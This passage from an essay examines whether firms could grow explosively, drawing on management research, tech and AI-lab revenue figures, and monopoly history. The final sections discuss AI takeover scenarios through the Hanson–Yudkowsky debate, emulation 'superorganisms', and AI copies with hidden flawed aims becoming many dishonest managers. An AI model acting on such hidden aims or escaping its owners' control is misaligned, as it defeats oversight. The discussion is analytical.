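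Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), they report that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants did. Among the most common reasons were that managers had left and directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few to other firms.

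The result supports Nelson and Winter in one respect, since some routines lasted for years and moved to new sites. But the routines also depended heavily on particular people, and a routine that disappears when one manager leaves is not much like a gene.

### Why copies go wrong

Much of what people know at work is tacit, like a baker's feel for whether dough needs more water. Teams have tacit knowledge too. The nurses on a ward may know which doctor to call about an unusual problem, although nobody has written it down.

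Copying is difficult even inside a single company, where nobody needs to hide anything from a rival. About 40% of the variation in management practices among American factories is between plants of the same firm. In 1996 Gabriel Szulanski published a study of 122 attempts to move a good practice from one part of a company to another, in eight companies. He called knowledge that was hard to move "sticky".

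Szulanski found that the main obstacles to transferring a practice were that recipients didn't know enough to use it, that nobody fully understood why it worked, and that the two groups had a difficult relationship. Motivation mattered less than managers often suppose when they blame failed transfers on pride or laziness. Szulanski relied on questionnaires, though, and people may be reluctant to admit that they didn't want to learn from another department.

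When nobody knows why a practice works, the safest plan is to copy everything. Twenty yes-or-no details allow about a million combinations, far too many to test separately. A firm's overall results aren't much help either. Branwen imagines a business owner whose only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions over the years but gets a single result, which isn't enough to tell whether the accountant or the location was to blame.

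Software is different because a copy of a program such as the game-playing system AlphaZero performs as well as the original, even if nobody understands why it plays so well.

### Copies that worked

Franchise chains copy one kind of organization thousands of times. They do this partly by making the work simple enough to put in a manual, and partly by discouraging changes. Szulanski and Robert Jensen studied Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of postal and business-service shops that expanded into Israel. The local franchisee at first adapted the business to Israeli conditions, and the network hardly grew. It grew rapidly after he went back to following the American system closely. This is a single case, but it suggests that he had changed details without knowing which ones mattered.

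Adding restaurants doesn't make a chain better at inventing dishes, but occasionally one of the copies produces something new. A McDonald's franchisee near Pittsburgh invented the Big Mac in 1967, and the company then put it on menus across the country. As in biological evolution, a variation appeared and was then copied accurately, but in this case a person designed the variation.

Intel applied similar discipline to chip manufacturing, which is far more complicated. Its engineers used to adjust a manufacturing process to suit each new factory, and the share of working chips often fell for months after the move. Under a policy called "Copy Exactly", the new factory had to match the original in everything that might affect the process, including equipment, chemicals and the lengths of pipes. New factories then reached the original's results much sooner.

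Intel's policy slows local improvement. An engineer with a better setting has to convince the people responsible for all the factories, and then every factory has to change together. March's simulation, described earlier, had a similar trade-off. An organization that taught its members too quickly lost the disagreements it could have learned from. Intel applied its method to its factories, where machines do most of the work, and not to the teams that designed its chips.

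The most ambitious of these copies was NUMMI, a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in Fremont, California. GM had closed its Fremont plant in 1982 after years of strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. NUMMI reopened it in 1984 under Toyota's management and hired most of its workers from the plant's former employees. Toyota sent trainers from Japan and flew hundreds of the Americans there to practise beside experienced workers.

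In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared three car plants in the mid-1980s. Assembling a car took 31 hours at a GM plant in Massachusetts, 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and 19 at NUMMI. By that measure, NUMMI had closed 80% of the gap between the GM and Toyota plants. It also copied part of Toyota's ability to improve, because Toyota's system asks workers to find the causes of defects and suggest better ways to do their jobs.

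This success required a great deal of attention from people who already knew the system, which Penrose said a growing firm lacks. GM owned half of NUMMI and could send managers to learn there, but it struggled for years to reproduce the results in its other plants. Bloom writes that the American car industry took at least two decades to understand and adopt Toyota's methods. One GM vice-president reportedly told a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The photographs would have shown the cord that workers pulled when they saw a problem, but not why the workers trusted their managers enough to pull it.

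## How close have the fastest-growing technology companies come to an explosion?

Online platforms, which connect their users with each other or with sellers and advertisers, came closer to explosive growth than any other businesses before the AI laboratories. They escape much of what holds other firms back because they can serve each new user quickly and at almost no cost. Google can give another person its search engine in a fraction of a second, whereas Toyota had to send trainers across the Pacific to copy one factory.

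### What makes platforms grow

Serving users so cheaply leaves a platform with more money to spend, but as at WhatsApp, improving the software still takes more programmers.

Network effects, in which each new user makes a product more useful to the others, as with telephones, also help companies grow. Links between people burden a firm whose staff must all keep in touch, but they are what a social network provides to its users. Doubling the users roughly quadruples the links. If people joined at a rate proportional to the number of links, r would be 2 and membership would explode until the network ran out of people. But this feedback only increases size, because it doesn't make anyone at the firm better at their job.

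Data can help a company improve its product and so collect more data. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on the car, the search engine can list the car first. That may attract more users, whose clicks provide more data. Returns diminish, though, because halving the error in an average usually takes four times as much data. Patrick Bajari, then Amazon's chief economist, and three colleagues (2019) studied the company's weekly sales forecasts. The forecasts for a product improved as its sales history got longer, but by less and less. Having more products in the same category hardly helped.

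Platforms also experiment on their visitors by showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested a new way of displaying advertising headlines, an idea that had been left for months as a low priority. The change raised revenue by 12%. A site with a hundred times as many visitors can detect effects a tenth as large, so growth makes a platform better at identifying which changes are improvements. But somebody still has to think of the changes, and most ideas fail the test.

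### The fastest years

This table compares an early year of very fast growth at four platforms with a later year. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is private, so its figures are unaudited and come from a staff memo and press reports.

| Company and year | Revenue | Growth in the year | Staff at year end | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon 1997 | $0.15bn | 839% | 614 | $0.24m |
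| Amazon 2000 | $2.8bn | 68% | 9,000 | $0.31m |
| Google 2003 | $1.5bn | 234% | 1,628 | $0.90m |
| Google 2007 | $16.6bn | 56% | 16,805 | $0.99m |
| Facebook 2010 | $2.0bn | 154% | 2,127 | $0.93m |
| Facebook 2016 | $27.6bn | 54% | 17,048 | $1.62m |
| ByteDance 2020 | $34bn | 111% | 110,000 | $0.31m |
| ByteDance 2023 | about $120bn | about 40% | about 150,000 | $0.80m |

All four companies grew by smaller percentages as they got bigger. In the growth law, the percentage rate is k × I^(r − 1), so we can estimate r from how far the rate falls as size increases. Google's revenue grew at a continuously compounded rate of 120% in 2003 and 45% in 2007. At the midpoint of its 2007 growth, the company was about 17 times as large as at the midpoint of its 2003 growth. That gives an r of about 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Amazon, 0.7 for Facebook and 0.5 for ByteDance.

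These estimates are probably too low, because the table starts in exceptional years, and almost any firm would slow down after growing by 839%. Facebook's growth fell to 37% in 2012, then recovered to 58% in 2014 after the company learned to sell advertising on phones. Still, none of the four companies comes close to the pattern expected when r is above 1.

Google's staff grew tenfold while its revenue grew elevenfold. An extra user cost the company very little, but it added about a thousand employees with each extra billion dollars of revenue.

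### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, a firm with $10 billion in sales is as likely to grow by 20% next year as one with $10 million. This is the r = 1 case, the boundary between growth that slows down and growth that explodes.

Economists have found that average growth follows the law fairly well among large, established firms. Small firms that survive tend to grow faster, but John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda (2013) found that this is mostly because small firms tend to be young. When they compared American firms of the same age, small firms did not grow faster.

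Large firms depart from Gibrat's law more clearly in how much their growth varies. Michael Stanley and colleagues (1996) studied listed American manufacturers from 1975 to 1991 and found that the standard deviation of growth fell roughly with the sixth root of size, so the growth of a firm a thousand times as large as another varies about a third as much. If a firm consisted of a thousand equal and independent parts, its growth would vary only about a thirtieth as much as that of one part, so the parts of real firms must tend to grow and shrink together. Very fast growth is therefore much rarer among large firms, even if their average growth is the same.

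### Superstar firms

Some large firms have nonetheless pulled away from their competitors. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and four colleagues, used American census data to show that the four largest firms' share of sales in the average retail industry rose from about 15% to 30% between 1982 and 2012. In manufacturing it rose from 38% to 43%. Productivity and patents also tended to grow faster in the industries that became more concentrated, which suggests that the leaders were often better at what they did.

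But a firm can become a superstar without improving. Autor and his colleagues argue that customers have become more sensitive to price and quality, perhaps because the internet makes comparison easier. Suppose a firm's sales are proportional to the fifth power of the value it offers for money. A firm that offers 10% more value than its rival then sells 1.6 times as much. If easier comparison raises the exponent from five to twenty, the firm sells 6.7 times as much as its rival without changing its product.

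This kind of growth is also limited, because a firm with 30% of its market can only roughly triple by taking the rest, and after that it can grow only as fast as the market does. Some of the leaders' success may also come from weak competition. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon reported in 2020 that the contribution of America's dominant firms to productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000. If these firms were getting ever better at improving themselves, their contribution should have risen.

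### The AI laboratories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has grown much faster than any of the platforms in the table did at a similar size. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The figures come from the company's filing for a stock market listing, and American rules require the annual accounts in such filings to be audited. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, so growth sped up slightly even as revenue rose more than a hundredfold in total. Over those years r was about 1.

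Most of the other published figures are unaudited run rates, which project a year's revenue from a short period. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's page. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that it had passed $9 billion by January 2026. One unnamed source put it above $65 billion at the end of July, and a November filing put it at $81 billion, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. The company calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Files S-1 for ANT IPO with $16.3B H1 2026 Revenue*. One unusually busy month can therefore raise the run rate.

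Quarterly revenue is steadier, and the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* multiplies it by four to get a yearly rate. The 2026 figures come from interim accounts, which don't have to be audited.

| Quarter ending | Quarterly revenue × 4 | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.5bn | |
| June 2025 | $3.1bn | 107% |
| September 2025 | $5.5bn | 77% |
| December 2025 | $8.2bn | 49% |
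| March 2026 | $18.9bn | 130% |
| June 2026 | $46.2bn | 144% |
| September 2026 | $67.8bn | 47% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue looked like an explosion. Comparing growth in the last quarter of 2025 with growth in the second quarter of 2026 gives an r of about 1.5, and a curve with that exponent would have reached infinity around October 2026. Instead, the growth rate fell by two thirds in the next quarter. Even the dollar increase in quarterly revenue shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimated that revenue barely grew from July to September. The November run rate suggests that growth then picked up.

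In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the slow quarter mainly on unpopular Claude models and a strong new model from OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, according to figures from The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue grew by $7.8 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third. So at least some of Anthropic's slowdown may have come from customers choosing a competitor, which is little evidence of any limit inside the company.

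OpenAI's numbers are less reliable because it hasn't published its accounts. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a difference in accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion two months later. The two companies' totals also aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

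Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and about $35 billion in revenue over the previous twelve months, or about $6.6 million per employee. Google had 32,467 employees and $38 billion in revenue in 2011, or about $1.2 million per employee.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff are five or six times as productive, because computers do most of the work its customers pay for. Financial Express reports that computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of revenue. Subtracting this leaves about $2.8 million of revenue a year per employee, before other costs. The company has come to depend less on adding people and much more on buying computers. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic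 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### The ceiling

Growth like Anthropic's can't last, whatever happens inside the company. If $65 billion grew tenfold every year, it would reach $65 trillion after three years. About three months later it would pass $118 trillion, the World Bank's figure for last year's world output, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

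The comparison is slightly unfair because revenue includes money that a firm passes on to its suppliers, while world output counts only the value added at each stage. But doubling the ceiling to allow for this would add less than four months. Faster world economic growth from AI would let the trend continue only if the economy also grew about tenfold a year. Analysts already expect the company's growth to slow sharply. Their average revenue forecast in *Anthropic Aktie* is $54.6 billion for 2026 and $126.9 billion for 2027, so growth would fall from roughly twelvefold to 2.3-fold.

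A slowdown in revenue is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. An AI system could keep getting better at designing its successor while its owner ran out of customers. Falling prices also make revenue a poor measure, since a laboratory that halves its prices has to sell twice as much to earn the same amount. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that we should count tokens, the small pieces of text that the models process. He has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI has been cutting its prices, but he is right that use can grow even when revenue doesn't. Token counts don't measure ability either, because a model can process a trillion tokens without getting any better.

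### Better firms or bigger markets?

Google's founders devised their method of ranking web pages at Stanford University in the late 1990s, before the company had any revenue. Google kept improving its search results and advertising auctions, but advertising still brought in 99% of its revenue in 2007. Several of its best-known later products, including YouTube and Android, came from firms it bought. Google's history looks much more like that of a company with one excellent product in a huge market than one that was getting faster at inventing things. Facebook, whose history is similar, bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

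Amazon and ByteDance have a better claim to have grown by improving themselves, because an ability each firm had built for one purpose helped it succeed at another. Amazon became good at running large numbers of computers for its own shop, then began renting computing power to other firms in 2006. By 2016, that business earned about three quarters of Amazon's operating profit. ByteDance first used its recommendation software for a news app, then applied what it had learned to short videos. But Amazon took years to turn its ability into a new business, ByteDance also reportedly spent about $1 billion advertising TikTok in 2018, and neither firm's growth kept accelerating.

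The AI laboratories are harder to judge. Their customers pay for ability, so much of their growth must come from better models, and a model that is good at programming can also help to build the next one. But the laboratories bought much of that improvement by spending investors' money on more chips and researchers. They can also sell the same model to millions of people, so a modest lead over a competitor may bring in a lot of revenue, as it does for any superstar firm. To find out whether a laboratory is getting better at improving itself, we would need to know whether each new step in ability takes less labour and computing than the last.

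## Were organizations held back from inside or from outside?

Some of Anthropic's slowdown in the summer of 2026 probably came from customers choosing OpenAI. Rivals, laws and supply shortages limit a firm from outside. Control loss, the traps of success and the time it takes to train managers limit it from inside. If inside limits kept organizations from an intelligence explosion, a firm with a different kind of worker, such as AI, might escape them. If rivals and governments prevented the explosion, they might also hold back an AI firm, however good its workers are.

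One test is to look at organizations that had few rivals or little to fear from the law. Their improvement should have sped up if outside limits had been holding them back, and stagnated anyway if the limits were inside. The test is imperfect because a firm without rivals has less reason to improve, and it is hard to tell whether a firm isn't trying to improve or can't.

### A company with its own army

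In 1600 the East India Company received a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It later built an army, which had around 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest parts of India. Few firms have been so free of outside checks, but in 1772 the company couldn't pay its debts. In 1773 the British government lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it.

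Much of the trouble came from inside. The company's employees in India traded on their own account and took large gifts from local rulers, while directors in London waited about a year for a reply to a letter. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: it is hard to get someone to pursue your aims when you can't fully observe what they do. The directors also kept raising the dividend as the debts grew. But outside events also hurt the company. A severe famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, smugglers undersold the company's tea in Britain, and a banking crisis in 1772 made it harder to borrow.

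Parliament then took the company over in stages. It set up a board to supervise the company in 1784, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and made it stop trading in the 1830s. The Crown took over its government of India in 1858, after a large rebellion. The state ended the company's power, but it first stepped in because the company was failing. The company kept conquering territory until the 1850s, but this growth did not make it better at trade.

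### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining around 1880. Its share had already fallen to roughly 64% by 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. After drillers struck oil in Texas in 1901, new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up there, partly because the state's antitrust laws made it hard for Standard to operate. These limits came from outside, but Standard also put less into growth than it could have, paying out about two thirds of its profits as dividends between 1882 and 1906.

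The court order split Standard into 34 companies. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that patents in oil-related technologies then rose by 14.9% relative to similar technologies. The paper counted a technology as oil-related if at least one of its patents from 1931 to 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. A field that had grown for any reason was more likely to contain such a patent, so this method may exaggerate the effect.

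One invention does fit their result. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil's Indiana subsidiary, had found a way to get about twice as much petrol from a barrel of crude oil. The limit came from inside the company, because head office in New York refused him the $1 million he wanted for equipment. The Indiana company was free to build the equipment after a court broke up Standard Oil.

### AT&T before and after the breakup

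AT&T had even more protection. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made over 90% of telecommunications equipment. AT&T kept inventing, and Bell Labs employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers in 1950, but it was slow to use what it invented. A government investigation in 1934 found that it was using fewer than half of its 9,255 patents. In the 1930s a Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape, but AT&T kept it off the market because it feared that people would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded.

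Regulation may explain some of this. If regulators let a company earn only a fixed return on its capital, they will eventually make it cut its prices when its costs fall, so it gains little by becoming more efficient.

The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, lobbied on AT&T's behalf. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the 1956 settlement required it to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

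Watzinger and colleagues compared these patents with others of the same age and type that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Over five years, other companies' citations of the AT&T patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Citations within telecommunications did not increase. AT&T's local telephone companies still refused to connect phones that Western Electric hadn't made, so a rival could use AT&T's technology but couldn't reach AT&T's customers. In the published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) describe the increase outside telecommunications as lasting.

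A second lawsuit split off AT&T's local telephone companies in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that patents in the technologies where AT&T had been active then rose by 19% relative to patents in similar technologies, or by about 1,065 a year, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. The patents also covered a wider range of technical categories. Other telecommunications companies raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to 6%, which suggests that the increase wasn't just a result of firms patenting more of their inventions. The former AT&T companies filed 24% fewer patents than they otherwise would have, although the number of important ones didn't fall. AT&T had apparently held back inventors outside the company more than its loss of protection hurt those inside.

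The breakup also freed AT&T from the 1956 ban on selling computers. If that ban had been the main thing holding it back, AT&T should have done well, since it had plenty of money and had invented both the transistor and Unix. Instead it lost money on its own computers, bought the computer maker NCR for about $7.5 billion in 1991, and gave NCR up five years later after heavy losses. The law was therefore not the only obstacle, but this doesn't prove that the limit was inside AT&T, because it also faced strong competitors such as IBM.

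### An economy run like one firm

Lenin wrote in 1917 that under socialism the whole of society would become a single office and a single factory. The Soviet Union came close to this. Planners in Moscow set targets for factories, which had no competitors and couldn't go bankrupt, and no court could break up the system.

By American estimates, the Soviet economy grew almost 6% a year in the 1950s but only about 2% a year in the early 1980s, although it was investing a larger share of its output by then. Its growth rate fell to about a third while its size roughly tripled, so it grew by about the same absolute amount each year. In the growth law, that corresponds to an r of about zero.

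Part of the problem was calculation. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that, under the conditions in which markets give the best possible outcome, a planner could also find it using linear optimization, a method the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped invent. But a plan for the whole economy would have had to set millions or billions of variables at once, far more than the computers of the time could handle. The paper notes that large companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, so better computers have already raised this limit.

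Better computers wouldn't have fixed the incentives. Suppose a factory manager finds a way to raise output by 10%. If he uses it at once, he earns a bonus this year, but the planners add 10% to all his later targets. If he raises output by 1% a year instead, he can earn a bonus every year for ten years, so an improvement that could have taken one year takes ten.

The Soviet Union faced outside limits. It spent heavily on its military rivalry with the United States, and Western governments restricted what it could buy. Some of its early growth had also come from moving farm workers into factories and copying foreign technology, neither of which could continue at the same pace forever. Still, the record fits inside limits better than outside ones, because neither the Soviet economy nor any of the three companies began to improve faster and faster when it had the most protection.

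### Do rivals hold firms back?

Competition limits a firm's size, but it usually seems to make the firm better. Stephen Nickell (1996) studied about 670 British companies and found that productivity grew faster in those with more competitors or smaller excess profits. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) scored 732 manufacturers in America, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

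Competition could improve management by closing down bad firms or by making managers try harder. A later study by Bloom, Van Reenen and two colleagues looked at English public hospitals, which rarely close for being badly managed. Hospitals with more rivals nearby were still better managed. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where an election might be close, which leaves more hospitals in those areas for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. The researchers used this to check that good management wasn't just a result of location.

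So removing a firm's rivals may let it grow but slow its improvement. If an AI would try hard to improve even without rivals, the stagnation of protected organizations is weaker evidence about what the AI could do.

### Who gets the gains?

Even a firm that tries hard to improve loses most of the benefit to others. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the gains from new technology in the American economy between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. If a dollar of research creates $20 of gains, a firm that keeps 2.2% gets back 44 cents, which isn't enough to repeat the research. Nordhaus counted all productivity growth as the result of innovation, including growth from university discoveries that nobody was trying to sell, so a firm probably keeps a larger share of the gains from what it invents on purpose. But society still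 gains much more than the firm does.

Leaks to rivals are one reason for the gap. Suppose ten firms each find an improvement of 1% a year. If they all keep their discoveries secret, each improves by 1% a year. If every discovery leaks immediately, each improves by about 10% a year, so the whole industry grows faster but no firm pulls ahead.

As part of his case against a single winner, Hanson listed factors in his debate with Yudkowsky that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap narrows with information leaks, shared technical standards and antitrust law, and widens if earlier wins help a competitor win again. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the spread of farming and industry was much less one-sided. He thought this was mainly because information had become leakier, which "seems to bode well for our future".

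Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on the list and added some of his own (Hanson and Yudkowsky). The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's laboratory hadn't. He also expected AI projects with conflicting values to share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists.

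Their disagreement partly comes down to whether rivals can copy an improvement before the leader has made many more. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported from a survey of 100 American firms that details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. The table shows how far ahead a leader would be if its rivals always had exactly what it had a year earlier:

| Leader's ability doubles every | Leader's ability compared with its rivals' |
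|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

A year's delay hardly matters at the speed of ordinary business, but it could be decisive in an explosion, because each doubling takes less time than the last while the delay stays the same. Leaks therefore explain well why no firm has pulled far ahead of its competitors so far, but they are a weaker reason to expect the same if improvement becomes much faster. Yudkowsky's reply only works if improvement does become that fast, which is the point in dispute.

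### Google and Meta in court

American courts have recently had the chance to break up two of the largest platforms and have so far declined. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, in part because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Instead, he ordered it to share some data and search results with rivals. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that those measures still weren't ready at a hearing on October 30, nearly a year after the final orders. Google and the Justice Department have both appealed. A group of states also wants a ban on paying for default status. Without one, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults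 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Dreid (2026) reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had monopolized the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange that auctions it. The government wanted Google to sell the exchange. In September 2026 she called such remedies "neither realistic nor needed", according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. She ordered Google to stop tying the two products together and to let competing software receive bids from its exchange on equal terms, under supervision for six years. An expert for the government's side estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20% to about 16.6%.

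Meta, which owns Facebook, won outright. The Federal Trade Commission wanted it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly. TikTok and YouTube had become real competitors, and people spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends.

Technology has so far done more than antitrust law to limit Google and Meta. Google's growth slowed between 2003 and 2007, and Facebook's between 2010 and 2016, years before any of these rulings. TikTok's recommendation software then weakened Meta's position more than five years of government litigation did. The law may have had less visible effects, since a company that expects a lawsuit may decide not to buy a promising rival.

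The answer varies among the older monopolies. New oil fields, and the companies that grew up on them, had cut into Standard Oil's market share before the Supreme Court ruled. AT&T is the clearest case where the law did more than competition did, because rivals had the technology to make telephones and carry long-distance calls but needed AT&T's permission to connect them to the local network.

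## Would AI workers that can be copied remove these limits?

The record of organizations with few rivals suggests that much of what slows them down is internal. A firm might avoid many of these internal problems by using AI workers that can do a human job and be copied with their skills and knowledge intact.

### The case for automated firms

Shulman (2010) made an early version of this case in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He considered brain emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to do the same work. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation when it was most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and then delete the copy. He thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take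 less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, then use the best student as the template for the next generation.

Robin Hanson described a society of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected most of them to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Employers would copy whole teams that had trained together, and the economy would double every month or so. But he expected many firms to compete.

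In a short post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. Dai argued that if every worker in a company were an AGI that shared the chief executive's goals, most of the costs that keep companies small would disappear. A country might put its whole economy under copies of one AGI.

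Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and history, gives the fullest description in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. Patel says he is only "25% sure" that his description is roughly right, so it is better read as a set of possibilities than as a forecast.

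### Training, memory and faithful copies

In the earlier example of the Penrose effect, a firm with 100 experienced managers could train at most 40 recruits a year. With AI workers, the firm can train one and copy it. If the training costs $10 million and the firm makes 10,000 copies, that is $1,000 per copy, so the firm can afford to train the AI for much longer than it could train each person.

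This assumes that the copies will do much the same job. A firm entering a new industry first has to acquire knowledge of that industry, and an AI worker may need months with real customers before it has learned anything worth copying.

Once copies have learned different things, the firm also has to combine what they know. Suppose one copy spends a year designing batteries while another spends it negotiating with suppliers. Patel expects a central AI to absorb both kinds of experience, from written summaries or through direct changes to the numbers that store what it has learned. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson thought there might be no easy way to merge minds that had adapted to different tasks, and that the best all-rounder might be much worse at each task than a specialist. If so, the firm could copy either specialist as often as it liked, but it would need more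 training to get one worker with both skills.

Copying also helps with lost knowledge, such as the skills Lockheed lost through layoffs. A firm could store its AI workers during a slump and restart them years later with their skills intact. It would have to keep computers that could run them, and the workers would not know about any changes made to the plane while they were stored.

As one safeguard, Shulman proposed replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that its aims could not drift. This would also erase whatever the copy had learned on the job, unless the firm had recorded it elsewhere.

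Replication fidelity improves the most, and Patel points out that a firm could duplicate a successful team as easily as a single worker. In the Price equation example, this would cut the loss in copying to zero, as long as the firm's advantage came entirely from its workers. But a restaurant may owe its success to its location or reputation, which copying the staff wouldn't reproduce. Patel also expects a firm's private data to matter more once skilled labour is easy to copy. General Motors might get engineers as good as Tesla's, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving.

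### Control loss at 99 percent

In the earlier example of control loss, managers passed on 90% of the head's intention, and a fifth pass lost money. If the managers are copies of the head and pass on 99%, a worker at the end of p passes produces 100 × 0.99^p, which exceeds the worker's cost of 60 for up to 50 passes. If the managers are also paid 60 each, the limit falls to 35 passes.

No firm would get that far, because it would run out of computers or customers long before control loss stopped its growth. With seven subordinates for every manager, it would have about 14 billion workers after twelve passes, and each worker would still produce 89.

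The 99% figure is only an assumption, though. A copy of the head will probably understand an instruction as the head meant it, and Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" once AIs can exchange their internal representations directly. But head office still has to decide which of a million events deserve its attention. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that AIs might do better with more restricted communication, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

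### Shared aims and coordination

Workers who share the head's aims don't need much monitoring. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists several other costs that come from differing values, such as deals that fall through because one side knows more than the other. The argument assumes that developers can give an AI the aims they intended and that it will keep them. If the original AI has a hidden flaw in its aims, every copy has it too, so a firm could have 30,000 dishonest managers where it might have had one.

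Hanson replied to Shulman that workers with the same aims can still coordinate badly. Two ambulance crews that both want to save as many people as possible may drive to the same accident and leave another unattended. He noted that loyalty has always been easier to get in a team than in a nation. He also thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits Shulman expected from shared aims, since an em could agree to the terms of its job before being copied.

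In *ai risk again* (2023), Hanson applied this to an intelligence explosion. He said large organizations are in effect "super-intelligences", and argued that an AI project that outgrew the rest of the world would have to be extremely good at managing its "now-enormous internal coordination problems". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent AI would be capable enough to coordinate itself easily. Hanson objected in the comments that the AI would be that capable only after an explosion, so its intelligence couldn't explain why its owners had failed to control its early growth. The same objection applies to coordination, because the AI has to handle a growing organization before it becomes superintelligent.

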